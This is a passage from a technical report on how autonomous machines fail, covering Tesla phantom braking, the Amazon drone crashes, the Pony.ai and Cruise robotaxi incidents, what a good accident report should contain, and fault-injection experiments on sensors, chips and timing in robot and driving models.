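The timing of the complaints doesn't show whether the updates worked either. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the case on 16 February 2022. By 4 May, after both updates, it had 758, according to its letter to Tesla that day (NHTSA, 2022). The updates could still have worked, because publicity brings in complaints about earlier events, and NHTSA links the volume of complaints to news coverage, a recall and the opening of the investigation. Later updates may also have helped, or owners may have grown used to the braking or given up reporting it. Nobody can separate these explanations without a similar group of cars that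 didn't get the updates.

Phantom braking also offers evidence for both sides of the dispute about radar. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have reduced them. But reports later dwindled even though the cars had not gone back to radar, as Tesla would expect if better software could solve the problem.

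A fix for phantom braking can make driving in poor visibility more dangerous. If a blurred shape in fog has to look more like a vehicle before the car brakes for it, the car will brake for fewer shadows but may also miss more real vehicles. Evidently with this risk in mind, NHTSA asked Tesla in July to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed detections.

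### What nine crashes can show

Nine crashes are enough to show that the failure happens, and some of the details, such as an alert immediately before impact, suggest how. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is about one for every 356,000, but estimating how often the failure happens would require knowing how far those cars drove with FSD engaged in fog, dust or glare.

There is also no comparison group. People crash in fog too, and FSD could conceivably do better than them. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024, which would help, but the totals aren't divided by visibility. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather, so the miles it drives in fog could be the easier ones. A better test would compare similar cars with and without the detector update, in the same places and weather.

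The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also conducting a separate audit. It noted in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's counting rule has also become stricter. In 2024 it counted a crash if FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and in 2026 the limit was 15 seconds.

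In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes from NHTSA filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but the public versions of the filings are so heavily redacted that it is hard to learn much from them. Unless NHTSA or Tesla discloses what the cameras recorded, nobody else can tell whether these crashes belong with the nine.

Owners' complaints are unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, because drivers seldom notice it before a crash. NHTSA lists none of the nine crashes as a complaint made to its defects office, whereas the office received more than a thousand complaints about phantom braking.

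## Accident and incident reports on drones, robotaxis and robots

An accident report is meant to explain one event, so it has room for more detail than a recall report, which covers a whole group of machines. Many accident reports still omit the details needed to tell a hardware fault from a software fault. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents, including some that involve drones. It determines a probable cause and can recommend changes, but it can't order a repair.

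### Two drones that switched off in the air

Amazon's MK30 is a delivery drone with six propellers that takes off, flies and lands by itself. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new MK30 software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that shortly before 10 a.m. one drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and cut the power to its propellers while still 217 feet (66 metres) up. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet.

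RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of NTSB record WPR25LA063, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The record lists no injuries.

Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported that false lidar readings had caused the drones' software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. The shutdown rule, which protects people near a landed drone from injury, seems to have worked as designed but with the wrong altitude.

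According to Bloomberg, the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. From 66 metres up, a lidar's pulse of light takes about 440 billionths of a second to reach the ground and come back. A raindrop half a metre below the sensor would reflect a little light back after about 3 billionths. Software can normally ignore such a faint reflection, but DroneDJ (2025) reported that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, and a more sensitive lidar might register the raindrop as the ground. This example only illustrates how rain could have caused the crashes, and it isn't certain that there was any rain.

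Bloomberg described the drones as flying through light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* later reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The agency's record lists visual meteorological conditions, but these don't rule out light rain, because the term describes how far a pilot can see and how close the clouds are.

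Both accounts could be partly right. The update might have made the lidar vulnerable to rain even though something else disrupted it that morning, or a weather station might have missed a brief shower over the range. Whether it was raining affects how Amazon should test its fix. If the failure required rain, spraying water at a drone would be a good test. If the air was dry, a drone could pass that test and still crash. Amazon could investigate the cause by running the recorded lidar signals through the old and new software, and by checking whether other drones with the update had flown normally on dry days.

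A broken lidar is a poor explanation for the crashes, whether or not rain contributed. Two lidars would have had to break independently within four minutes of each other, whereas both drones had the same new software, so a systematic fault is much more likely. If rain was also necessary, the crashes come close to an interaction failure, because neither the update nor the effect of rain on the sensor would have caused them alone.

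The previous model, the MK27, also detected landings with squat switches, two metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in when the drone touched down. A person familiar with the drones told Bloomberg that the MK27 accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. A false landing reading from the lidar in mid-air would therefore not have been enough on its own.

The MK30 has no squat switches. Bloomberg couldn't establish why Amazon removed them, but noted that engineers often leave out parts to save money and weight. One of its sources pointed out that Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

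Amazon called Bloomberg's story misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that "replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident", and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. In this failure, the old voting rule would probably have kept the propellers turning, unless at least one switch had also falsely signalled a landing. Amazon does have a point in general, because switches can stick or break, and a design with more parts isn't always safer.

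The software might also have caught the error without extra sensors. A drone falling freely from 66 metres takes about 3.7 seconds to reach the ground, so if the lidar indicates a landing one second after a correct reading of 66 metres, it must be wrong. This check wouldn't have helped if the false altitude had dropped gradually, and neither Bloomberg nor FLYING reported whether it did.

Amazon paused its commercial flights in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the "primary reason". It pointed to dust around Phoenix, which it said could lead to inaccurate altitude data in extremely rare cases. The dust problem makes the rain explanation more plausible, since it shows that particles in the air can disturb the MK30's altitude readings, but it isn't evidence that rain fell in Oregon. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems on 12 March, and Amazon resumed deliveries in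 April. The company told Bloomberg that it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, which would go further than undoing the faulty update.

Some accounts of the crashes are less careful. DroneDJ wrote that both drones fell from more than 200 feet, although one fell from 183 feet. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction" and presents the rain as fact. Neither Bloomberg nor FLYING identified a learned model that made a mistake. A count of AI failures based on the database would include this incident, even though the fault may have been in ordinary altitude software.

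### How much a drone report contains

Investigators often depend on the operator for their account of an accident. In February 2025, Amazon was testing how its MK30 drone responds when it can't land where it planned. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), employees had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone above the MK30, and the test ended in a collision. Amazon supplied this description, and Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) notes that the NTSB did not travel to the scene.

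Relying on the operator's own review is reasonable for a crash on a closed range that hurt nobody, and an operator can find the right answer. When an Amazon MK27 lost power in 2023, the company's review found that someone had installed an insufficiently charged battery. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023), the NTSB gave the use of that battery as the probable cause. But an outsider can understand and check a claim about a battery fairly easily, and would find a claim about altitude software much harder to check without the code and the recorded signals.

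Two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025. According to FLYING, flight-tracking data showed the first drone at about 200 feet in its last broadcast, while the crane operator estimated that the collisions happened at 150 to 165 feet. The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet before losing contact, but it isn't clear whether it hit the crane before or after that descent. These figures help locate the drones but don't show whether the cameras missed the crane, the software detected it too late, or the drones had no way to avoid an obstacle at that height.

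The NTSB does not investigate some incidents. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and made an emergency landing. The NTSB called this a "non-action event", although the FAA looked into it. A few months later, another MK30 crashed into an apartment building near Dallas, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*.

Minor incidents are worth recording because the same fault can have mild or serious effects depending on where the drone is. A false landing signal, for example, does no damage if the drone is an inch above its pad. FAA's *UAS Flight Anomaly Report* is a form for reporting minor unexpected events, and the agency promises not to use the data to punish operators, which should encourage honest reporting. The reports would be most useful if operators also recorded the software version, because the FAA could then see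 whether such events became more common after an update.

### A false alarm in a Pony.ai car

A check meant to make a machine safer can also cause a crash. On 28 October 2021, a test car from the self-driving company Pony.ai turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a street sign on the median, injuring no one. According to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a diagnostic had wrongly detected a mismatch in the car's location and shut down the driving system less than two and a half seconds before the crash.

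The supposed mismatch was a rounding error. Computers store many fractions only approximately, so a typical program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004. If two parts of the software calculate the same position in different ways, their answers may differ by a similarly small amount. A diagnostic that requires an exact match would raise an alarm even though the car is in the right place. Pony.ai didn't publish its code, so the check may not have worked exactly this way, but this explanation fits the company's description. The solution is to allow a small tolerance, as engineers must when they compare a replay with the original run.

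This was a systematic fault in ordinary code. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all the affected cars the next day. Nothing in its account suggests a fault in the car's sensors, chip or learned model.

The correction removed one false alarm, but another diagnostic might still shut down the driving system in a moving car, which Pony.ai listed as the safety risk. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour), it could have covered up to 25 metres between the shutdown and the crash, while hard braking would have stopped it in about 7. The company did not give the car's speed or say whether the car braked after the shutdown or whether anyone was at the wheel, so an outsider can't tell whether it had a sensible way of stopping when its driving system shut down.

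The recall covered only three driving systems, all Pony.ai's own, but the filing names the affected software releases and explains what went wrong, which makes it more informative than many filings for recalls of thousands of cars. Pony.ai filed it only after NHTSA told the company in February 2022, nearly four months after the repair, that the agency believed there was a safety defect. By then California had suspended the company's permit for driverless testing. NHTSA called the recall the "first recall of an automated driving system", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

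### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In a much worse accident two years later, a false alarm probably reduced the harm. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent reconstructed the crash as follows, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

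| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the car begin its final stop |
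| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to determine which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, she was largely hidden from the lidar sensors used for tracking, with only one raised leg in view, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

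The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. The dragging therefore seems to have required two errors, because the car would have stayed where it was if it had identified the impact location correctly, and probably also if its map had been correct.

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which is surprising given the finding that the map was wrong. Exponent evidently didn't count the map error as a software fault, but NHTSA counts data as part of a vehicle's software, and the mislabelled lane would qualify as a fault under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues. A reader who saw only the sentence about hardware and software might conclude that nothing in the car needed fixing.

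Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues instead in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the absence of a broken part shows why companies also have to look for functional insufficiencies. The blocked lidar view is a clear example. But a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car came to rest, so the sensors as a whole captured useful evidence. The software briefly detected her legs but then failed to classify or track them.

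Better tracking of the pedestrian's location could have prevented the dragging, as could a simple rule against moving after hitting something that might be a person. Training the model to recognise pedestrians more reliably wouldn't have been enough. The software had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference after the collision because the car then treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

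### The wheel-speed alarm

The Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian could have continued for as much as 100 feet, but it stopped earlier because of what looked like a hardware fault. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others because it was on top of the pedestrian's leg.

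So the sensor was probably working, and the diagnostic misinterpreted a correct reading. An engineer who had only the fault log might have replaced a working sensor and ended the investigation. Quinn Emanuel reported that the wheel spun on the leg, while Exponent reported only that the wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. Cruise built the car on the Chevrolet Bolt, whose motor drives the front wheels, so the leg may instead have slowed the rear wheel.

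According to Exponent, the diagnostic triggered an "immediate stop". Koopman objects that the car was designed to slow down gradually in this state. The timing supports Koopman, because the car took three more seconds to stop and its top speed during the dragging was only 7.7 miles per hour. Even if it was still going that fast when the diagnostic triggered, it braked at about 1.2 metres per second squared, roughly a sixth of hard braking.

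It was lucky that the alarm went off, because nobody designed the wheel-speed check to detect a trapped person, and it might have missed someone in a different position. A tally of false alarms would not distinguish this San Francisco case, in which one stopped a car that should never have moved, from the Pony.ai crash, in which one shut down a car that should have kept driving.

### Could the car have avoided her?

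Exponent calculated that to avoid the pedestrian completely, the car would have had to request the brakes no later than the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. That would have left no time to detect her first. Exponent therefore concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman thinks the car should have reacted sooner. It had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. The driving system checked whether either would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The car had also accelerated while she was walking across its lane, because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating then may have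 broken a California traffic rule.

The disagreement is mostly about when the emergency began. The car had almost no chance of avoiding the pedestrian if it began when she landed in the lane, but had time to slow down if it began when the Nissan was about to hit her, even though the car couldn't know where she would land. Koopman's view seems better for designing a car, because braking a little for a likely accident in the next lane does almost no harm. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more relevant to blame, and it applies only to the first impact. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would not have driven on afterwards.

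### What Cruise reported

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems and attributed the problem to the software that detects collisions. Cruise said that with its update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update may well keep a car still after such a collision without correcting the map or the blocked lidar view, but the report mentions neither, so someone who read only the report would not learn that the map had played a part.

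Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this defect. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate is right and the risk was constant, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%. One accident is therefore consistent with the estimate, but it makes the 100-million-mile end look doubtful.

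According to Koopman's timeline, Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA and included it only in the 30-day report. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met with regulators on 3 October. NHTSA received the full video that day, but anyone relying on the first two written reports would have missed the worst part of the accident.

Journalists had even less information. Cruise showed them a 21-second video that ended at about the moment of impact, and told several of them that the car had stopped completely right afterwards. The communications staff didn't know this was false when they wrote the statement, but according to Quinn Emanuel, the team kept giving it out after senior members had learned that the car had moved.

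The later investigation also warrants caution. Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Cruise paid for the review and supplied the documents and data, and Exponent acknowledged that it had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Its timeline could still be right. Exponent's admission that a human driver would have stopped is particularly credible because it was unwelcome to Cruise. The finding that no hardware failed is harder to assess, since the public can't see all the data behind it.

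### Factory arms, surgical robots and humanoids

The cause of a workplace robot accident can also be hard to find. US employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries at work to OSHA. If a robot arm crushes the hand of someone clearing a jam, a report may show the injury, the task and whether the worker was inside the safety fence without showing why the arm moved. A colleague may have pressed the start button, dust may have blocked a sensor, or the controller may have restarted after a dip in voltage.

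The cause may not matter much to the employer, because the arm couldn't have moved for any of these reasons if the worker had cut the power first. But the manufacturer needs to know the cause, because other factories may have the same arm.

Hospitals and manufacturers report malfunctions of surgical robots to the FDA. A surgeon normally controls such a robot throughout the operation, so a worn cable, a delayed signal or a slip of the surgeon's hand may make an instrument move unexpectedly even if no learned model is involved. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of operations as well as the number of reports, and reports may increase just because hospitals get better at reporting.

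The only public evidence of an accident with a humanoid robot may be a video. If the video shows the robot suddenly swinging an arm and knocking over a bystander, it is good evidence that the arm moved, but it doesn't show what the policy had commanded. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, so a joint reading that arrived 10 milliseconds late would leave no visible trace. Editing can remove more evidence, as the Cruise video shows.

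If the company then blames a loose cable, the strength of its explanation depends on what evidence it releases. A photograph would show that the cable was loose after the accident, but the fall might have loosened it. A recording in which the joint's position signal disappears just before the arm swings would be much stronger evidence. An independent engineer could go further by repeating the movement with the cable connected and disconnected, using the same policy. Until someone does that, the video could show the result of a bad policy, a bad cable or an operator pressing the wrong button.

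### What an adequate report would contain

The documents on the drone and robotaxi crashes differ greatly in how much they let an outsider check.

| Document | Software version | Timing | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB's probable cause for the MK30 | "Recent software update" | None | Wrong altitude from the update |
| Pony.ai's recall report | Exact releases | Shutdown less than 2.5 seconds before the crash | Diagnostic misread a rounding error |
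| Exponent's review for Cruise | Blacked out | To a hundredth of a second near the impact | Wrong impact location and a map error |
| Cruise's recall report | Production dates, but no release number | None within the crash | Collision detection software |

Newer recalls have some of the same limits. In August 2026, the self-driving company Avride recalled 223 driving systems that might change lanes without leaving a safe distance. NHTSA (2026) identifies them by their software, which is older than release RC-01-05. That is enough to find the affected cars, but NHTSA (2026) doesn't explain whether they failed to detect other vehicles or detected them and planned badly.

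Sometimes a company gives several causes without separating them. Cruise recalled its cars in August 2024 because they might brake unexpectedly with another road user close behind. According to NHTSA's summary of the filing, the car might mispredict the other road user's path, lose sensor precision because that road user was so close, or react wrongly to something ahead. The first is a prediction problem, and the second starts with the sensors. Cruise's updates improved perception, prediction and planning together, and its data showed less hard braking afterwards, but we can't tell from this which cause had mattered most.

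An adequate report would first identify the machine exactly, including its software release, the version of its weights, its computer and sensor models, and any recent changes. In the MK30 case, investigators could then compare drones with and without the update. Exponent had the version numbers for the Cruise car, but the public copy hides them, so outsiders can't check whether a later crash involved the same software.

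An accident report would also include the sensor signals from before the failure, with the time each was captured and the time it reached the software. For a drone, that means the raw lidar reflections as well as the altitude calculated from them. If the reflections look normal but the altitude is wrong, the fault is probably in the software. If the reflections are wrong, investigators can look for rain, dust or a damaged sensor. They would also need both the commands sent to the motors and a measurement of what the motors did, because the commands alone can't show whether a motor jammed.

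The report should also include the machine's own fault alerts, but only as evidence. Pony.ai's car wrongly detected a location mismatch, and Cruise's car registered a sensor failure when the sensor was probably fine. An investigator should check each alert against an independent measurement before treating it as a cause.

Many of these records disappear unless someone preserves them. Koopman found no mention of Cruise having a methodical plan to preserve the vehicle's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading its data. A company that updates a crashed machine before copying its software may destroy the best evidence it has. The report should therefore state who collected the data, when, and what is missing.

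Investigators should then describe the tests they ran to find the cause, including those that suggested other causes. For the MK30, the most useful test would be to give the old software the same lidar signals and see whether it also detected a landing. The result would show whether the update made the difference or the NTSB's one-sentence explanation needs revising. The report should also state how many similar machines had flown with the update and for how long.

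Some of this would expose trade secrets, and companies will object. They could give the code and raw recordings to investigators in confidence and publish the release number, the sequence of events and the test results. The work also costs money, and an incident as minor as a clipped internet cable doesn't justify months of analysis. But saving the recordings and noting the software version costs little, so an operator can do it after every incident, before anyone knows whether the same fault will later cause a serious accident.

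## Experiments that inject faults into sensors, chips, timing and actuators

Accident investigators often have to infer which of several faults caused a failure. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a chosen fault in a laboratory and compare that run with a normal run that is otherwise identical.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each injected fault by its type, activation condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. For example, a camera image might freeze for two seconds as a car enters a junction, with a missed pedestrian as the expected hazard. Engineers can inject these faults entirely in simulation or on real computing hardware connected to a simulated road. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench with real hardware, where users can delay the timestamps on sensor data, alter the sensors' stored positions to mimic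 a knock, and flip bits in the processors while the driving software runs.

### Moved, black and frozen cameras

Many recent experiments test vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects such as bowls and drawers. The arm usually has one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist.

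*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models, changing one condition at a time. A model called π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks. Moving the scene camera lowered its success to 15.8%, while blur and other image noise lowered it only to 79.4%.

Some of these moves, such as placing the camera twice as far away, were much larger than a loose bracket would allow. Others only turned the camera on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees, but even this can cause failures. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses the same tests and reports that a model trained only on the normal view fell from 91.1% to 45.7% in what appears to be this category.

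*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of black and frozen camera images on π0.5 (a successor to π0) and NVIDIA's GR00T, using 450 simulated episodes per condition. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 completed 28.9% of tasks and GR00T completed 51.6%. When it was frozen, each completed less than 10%. Both models relied more on the wrist camera, completing about an eighth of tasks when its image was black and almost none when it was frozen.

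Much of the difference between the two faults does not appear in the success rates. The table gives results for π0.5 when its wrist camera failed at the start of an episode, with 150 episodes in each column.

| Share of episodes | Working camera | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Kept up a contact force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
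| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A black image could change the arm's direction at once. A frozen image looks valid, so for the first second the arm moved almost as it would have with a working camera. After two and a half seconds, its direction was almost unrelated to the correct one. The arm presumably kept pushing because the image never showed it getting closer. A frozen image should be easy to detect, because sensor noise means that two genuine images are almost never identical.

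Frozen images did little harm in Huang and colleagues' driving simulations, but those freezes lasted at most three seconds, while the robot's images stayed frozen until the end.

GR00T dropped the object in 6.7% of episodes when the wrist camera went black after it had gripped an object, compared with 4.0% when the image froze. A version trained without readings of the arm's own position dropped the object in 42.7% of episodes when the camera went black. Those readings come from the joints, so a camera fault does not affect them.

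Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with the scene camera black, five with the scene camera frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successes, the arm touched something it shouldn't have.

### Flipped bits and defective chips

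A cosmic ray or another energetic particle can turn a stored 0 into a 1. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains that the effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven hold the fraction. If the stored number is 0.5, flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.504, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can swamp every other number in the calculation.

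Most bit flips have no noticeable effect. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that the lowest bits had a minimal effect on the accuracy of several image networks. A flip may also go unnoticed because the network multiplies the corrupted number by nearly zero, or because the right answer scores so far above the others that a small error can't change the result.

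The effect of a bit flip also depends on which network it reaches. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected random bit errors into an AI agent that plays Minecraft, with at least 100 trials per setting. A language model plans the agent's subtasks, and a smaller network, the controller, chooses each movement. The agent's success rate collapsed when about one bit in 50 million was wrong in the planner's calculations. With errors in the controller, the agent kept succeeding until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong.

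The controller makes a new decision at every step, so it can soon correct a bad one, but the agent may follow a bad plan from the planner for hundreds of steps. The planner is also vulnerable to numerical errors because large language models contain a few unusually large values and repeatedly rescale their numbers using statistics such as the average. In one example, a fault changed that average from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted all the numbers the network then rescaled.

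The effect of an error also depended on what the agent was doing. Errors mostly caused detours while it was looking for trees, but could stop it from finishing while it was chopping one down. Xie and colleagues reduced the damage by having the chip replace any result outside the normal range with zero, which added about 0.1% to chip area and power. Zero is usually still wrong, but it is much closer to the correct result than an enormous number.

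Much of this research goes back to Li and colleagues' *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017). Researchers still have not agreed on a safe error rate. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in one set of experiments accuracy dropped sharply at one wrong bit in ten million, while in another it only began to drop above one in 100,000. Because these results differ a hundredfold, a figure for one network and chip is a poor guide to another.

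Tests that flip random bits can also miss the worst cases. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied flips chosen by an attacker and found that the damaging bits are concentrated in a few layers that produce the robot's actions. When the researchers imitated 100 such flips on a real robot, it failed all 20 trials. An attack isn't a hardware failure, but a particle could hit the same bits by chance, and a random test would probably never try them.

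A bit flip caused by a particle is transient, so repeating the calculation usually gives the right answer, but the Facebook processor core that always got the same power of 1.1 wrong had a lasting defect. Both kinds of fault can cause silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without any error signal. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes, and notes that the corruption can slip past error-correcting codes. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), most earlier studies injected transient faults, so researchers know less about chips with permanent defects.

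A defective chip can also do damage during training, before anyone builds the robot. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues while others cause lasting harm, and that the error with the largest immediate deviation isn't necessarily the most harmful. A lasting error ends up in the weights. If the robot later failed because of it, engineers who replayed the failure on a healthy computer would reproduce it and correctly trace it to the weights, but they might never learn that a defective chip had put the error there.

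### Searching for dangerous faults in a self-driving car

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, flipped bits in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving software during 2,400 simulated drives. The software crashed or hung in 7.35% of the drives, and a backup system could detect these failures. In 1.9%, the flip changed a steering, throttle or brake command, but no drive became unsafe. The software soon calculated new commands from new images, and filters smoothed out sudden jumps. A brief wrong command also rarely matters on an empty road.

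To find the exceptions, the researchers built a tool called DriveFI. At each moment it calculates a safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if it reduces a positive margin to zero or below.

Testing every type of fault at every camera frame would have taken 615 days for a single driving scenario. The researchers had 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, and each scenario had 2,400 frames. That gives 98,400 combinations, each needing a nine-minute simulation.

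They therefore used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving software and the car depend on one another. They fitted it to simulated drives with and without random faults. For each frame, they set one variable to its corrupted value, used the network to predict the car's motion one step later, and recalculated the safety margin.

This search covered three city scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source software, drove the car. In under four hours it selected 561 faults as critical. The researchers then simulated all 561, and 460 (82%) brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or took it out of its lane. Those 460 faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typical dangerous moments came when the software first detected a pedestrian, or when the car was in a bend with no car ahead to follow.

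By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. This comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage. The three scenarios had 295,200 combinations of fault and frame, and at least 460 were dangerous, so 5,000 random picks from these combinations should have included about eight dangerous ones. The random injections were probably milder on average, since many flipped only a bit or two.

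DriveFI created its critical faults by overwriting the output of a whole software module with an extreme value, not by flipping bits. The experiment doesn't show how often a real chip would produce that value, so it is better evidence about when a car is vulnerable than about how likely it is to fail.

### Extra delay

At 30 metres per second, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay costs a car 6 metres before it begins to brake:

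30 × 0.2 = 6 metres

Suppose the car would otherwise have stopped just short of a stationary truck, braking at 7 metres per second squared. With 6 metres less to brake in, it still has some speed when it reaches the truck:

√(2 × 7 × 6) ≈ 9 metres per second

That is about 20 miles per hour. Timing faults have also made cars brake unnecessarily, as in Tesla's recall 21V-846, but you can't tell from a recall filing how much delay a model tolerates.

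In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delays affect robot arms. They made the target objects in four LIBERO tasks move, added delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and ran 200 trials for each success rate. When π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. When it had to pick up a bowl moving at the same speed, the same delay cut its success rate only from 86.5% to 74.0%. With objects that barely moved, even a delay of 200 milliseconds lowered the success rate by just a few percentage points.

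Delay does harm partly because the image is out of date by the time the arm acts on it. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres, which is two-thirds of the error the task allows. An arm that stops to wait for each new plan also falls behind its target. Wen and colleagues treat both effects as if they made the target faster, multiplying its real speed by

λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in the images' age) + b × (waiting steps per action)

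They then look up how often the robot succeeds at that higher speed without any delay. The numbers a and b measure how sensitive a model is to old images and to waiting in a particular task. For π0.5 opening a moving drawer, a is −0.03 and b is 1.41. A delay of 200 milliseconds triples the average age of the images, which is a relative increase of 2, and makes the arm wait four steps for every five actions:

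λ = 1 − 0.03 × 2 + 1.41 × 0.8 ≈ 2.07

So the delay makes the drawer about as hard to open as one moving twice as fast. Almost all the effect comes from waiting, which suggests keeping the arm moving while the computer works. When Wen and colleagues did this, π0.5's success on the drawer task recovered almost fully. The formula's predictions for π0.5 were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at delays the team had not used to fit it.

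*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes real-time chunking, a more elaborate way to keep the arm moving, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, each lasting 20 milliseconds. The computer starts computing the next plan while the arm is still following the current one. The new plan keeps the actions that the arm will have completed by the time it is ready, and the rest continue smoothly from them. Otherwise, the old plan might go over an obstacle and the new one under it, and the arm would jerk when it switched.

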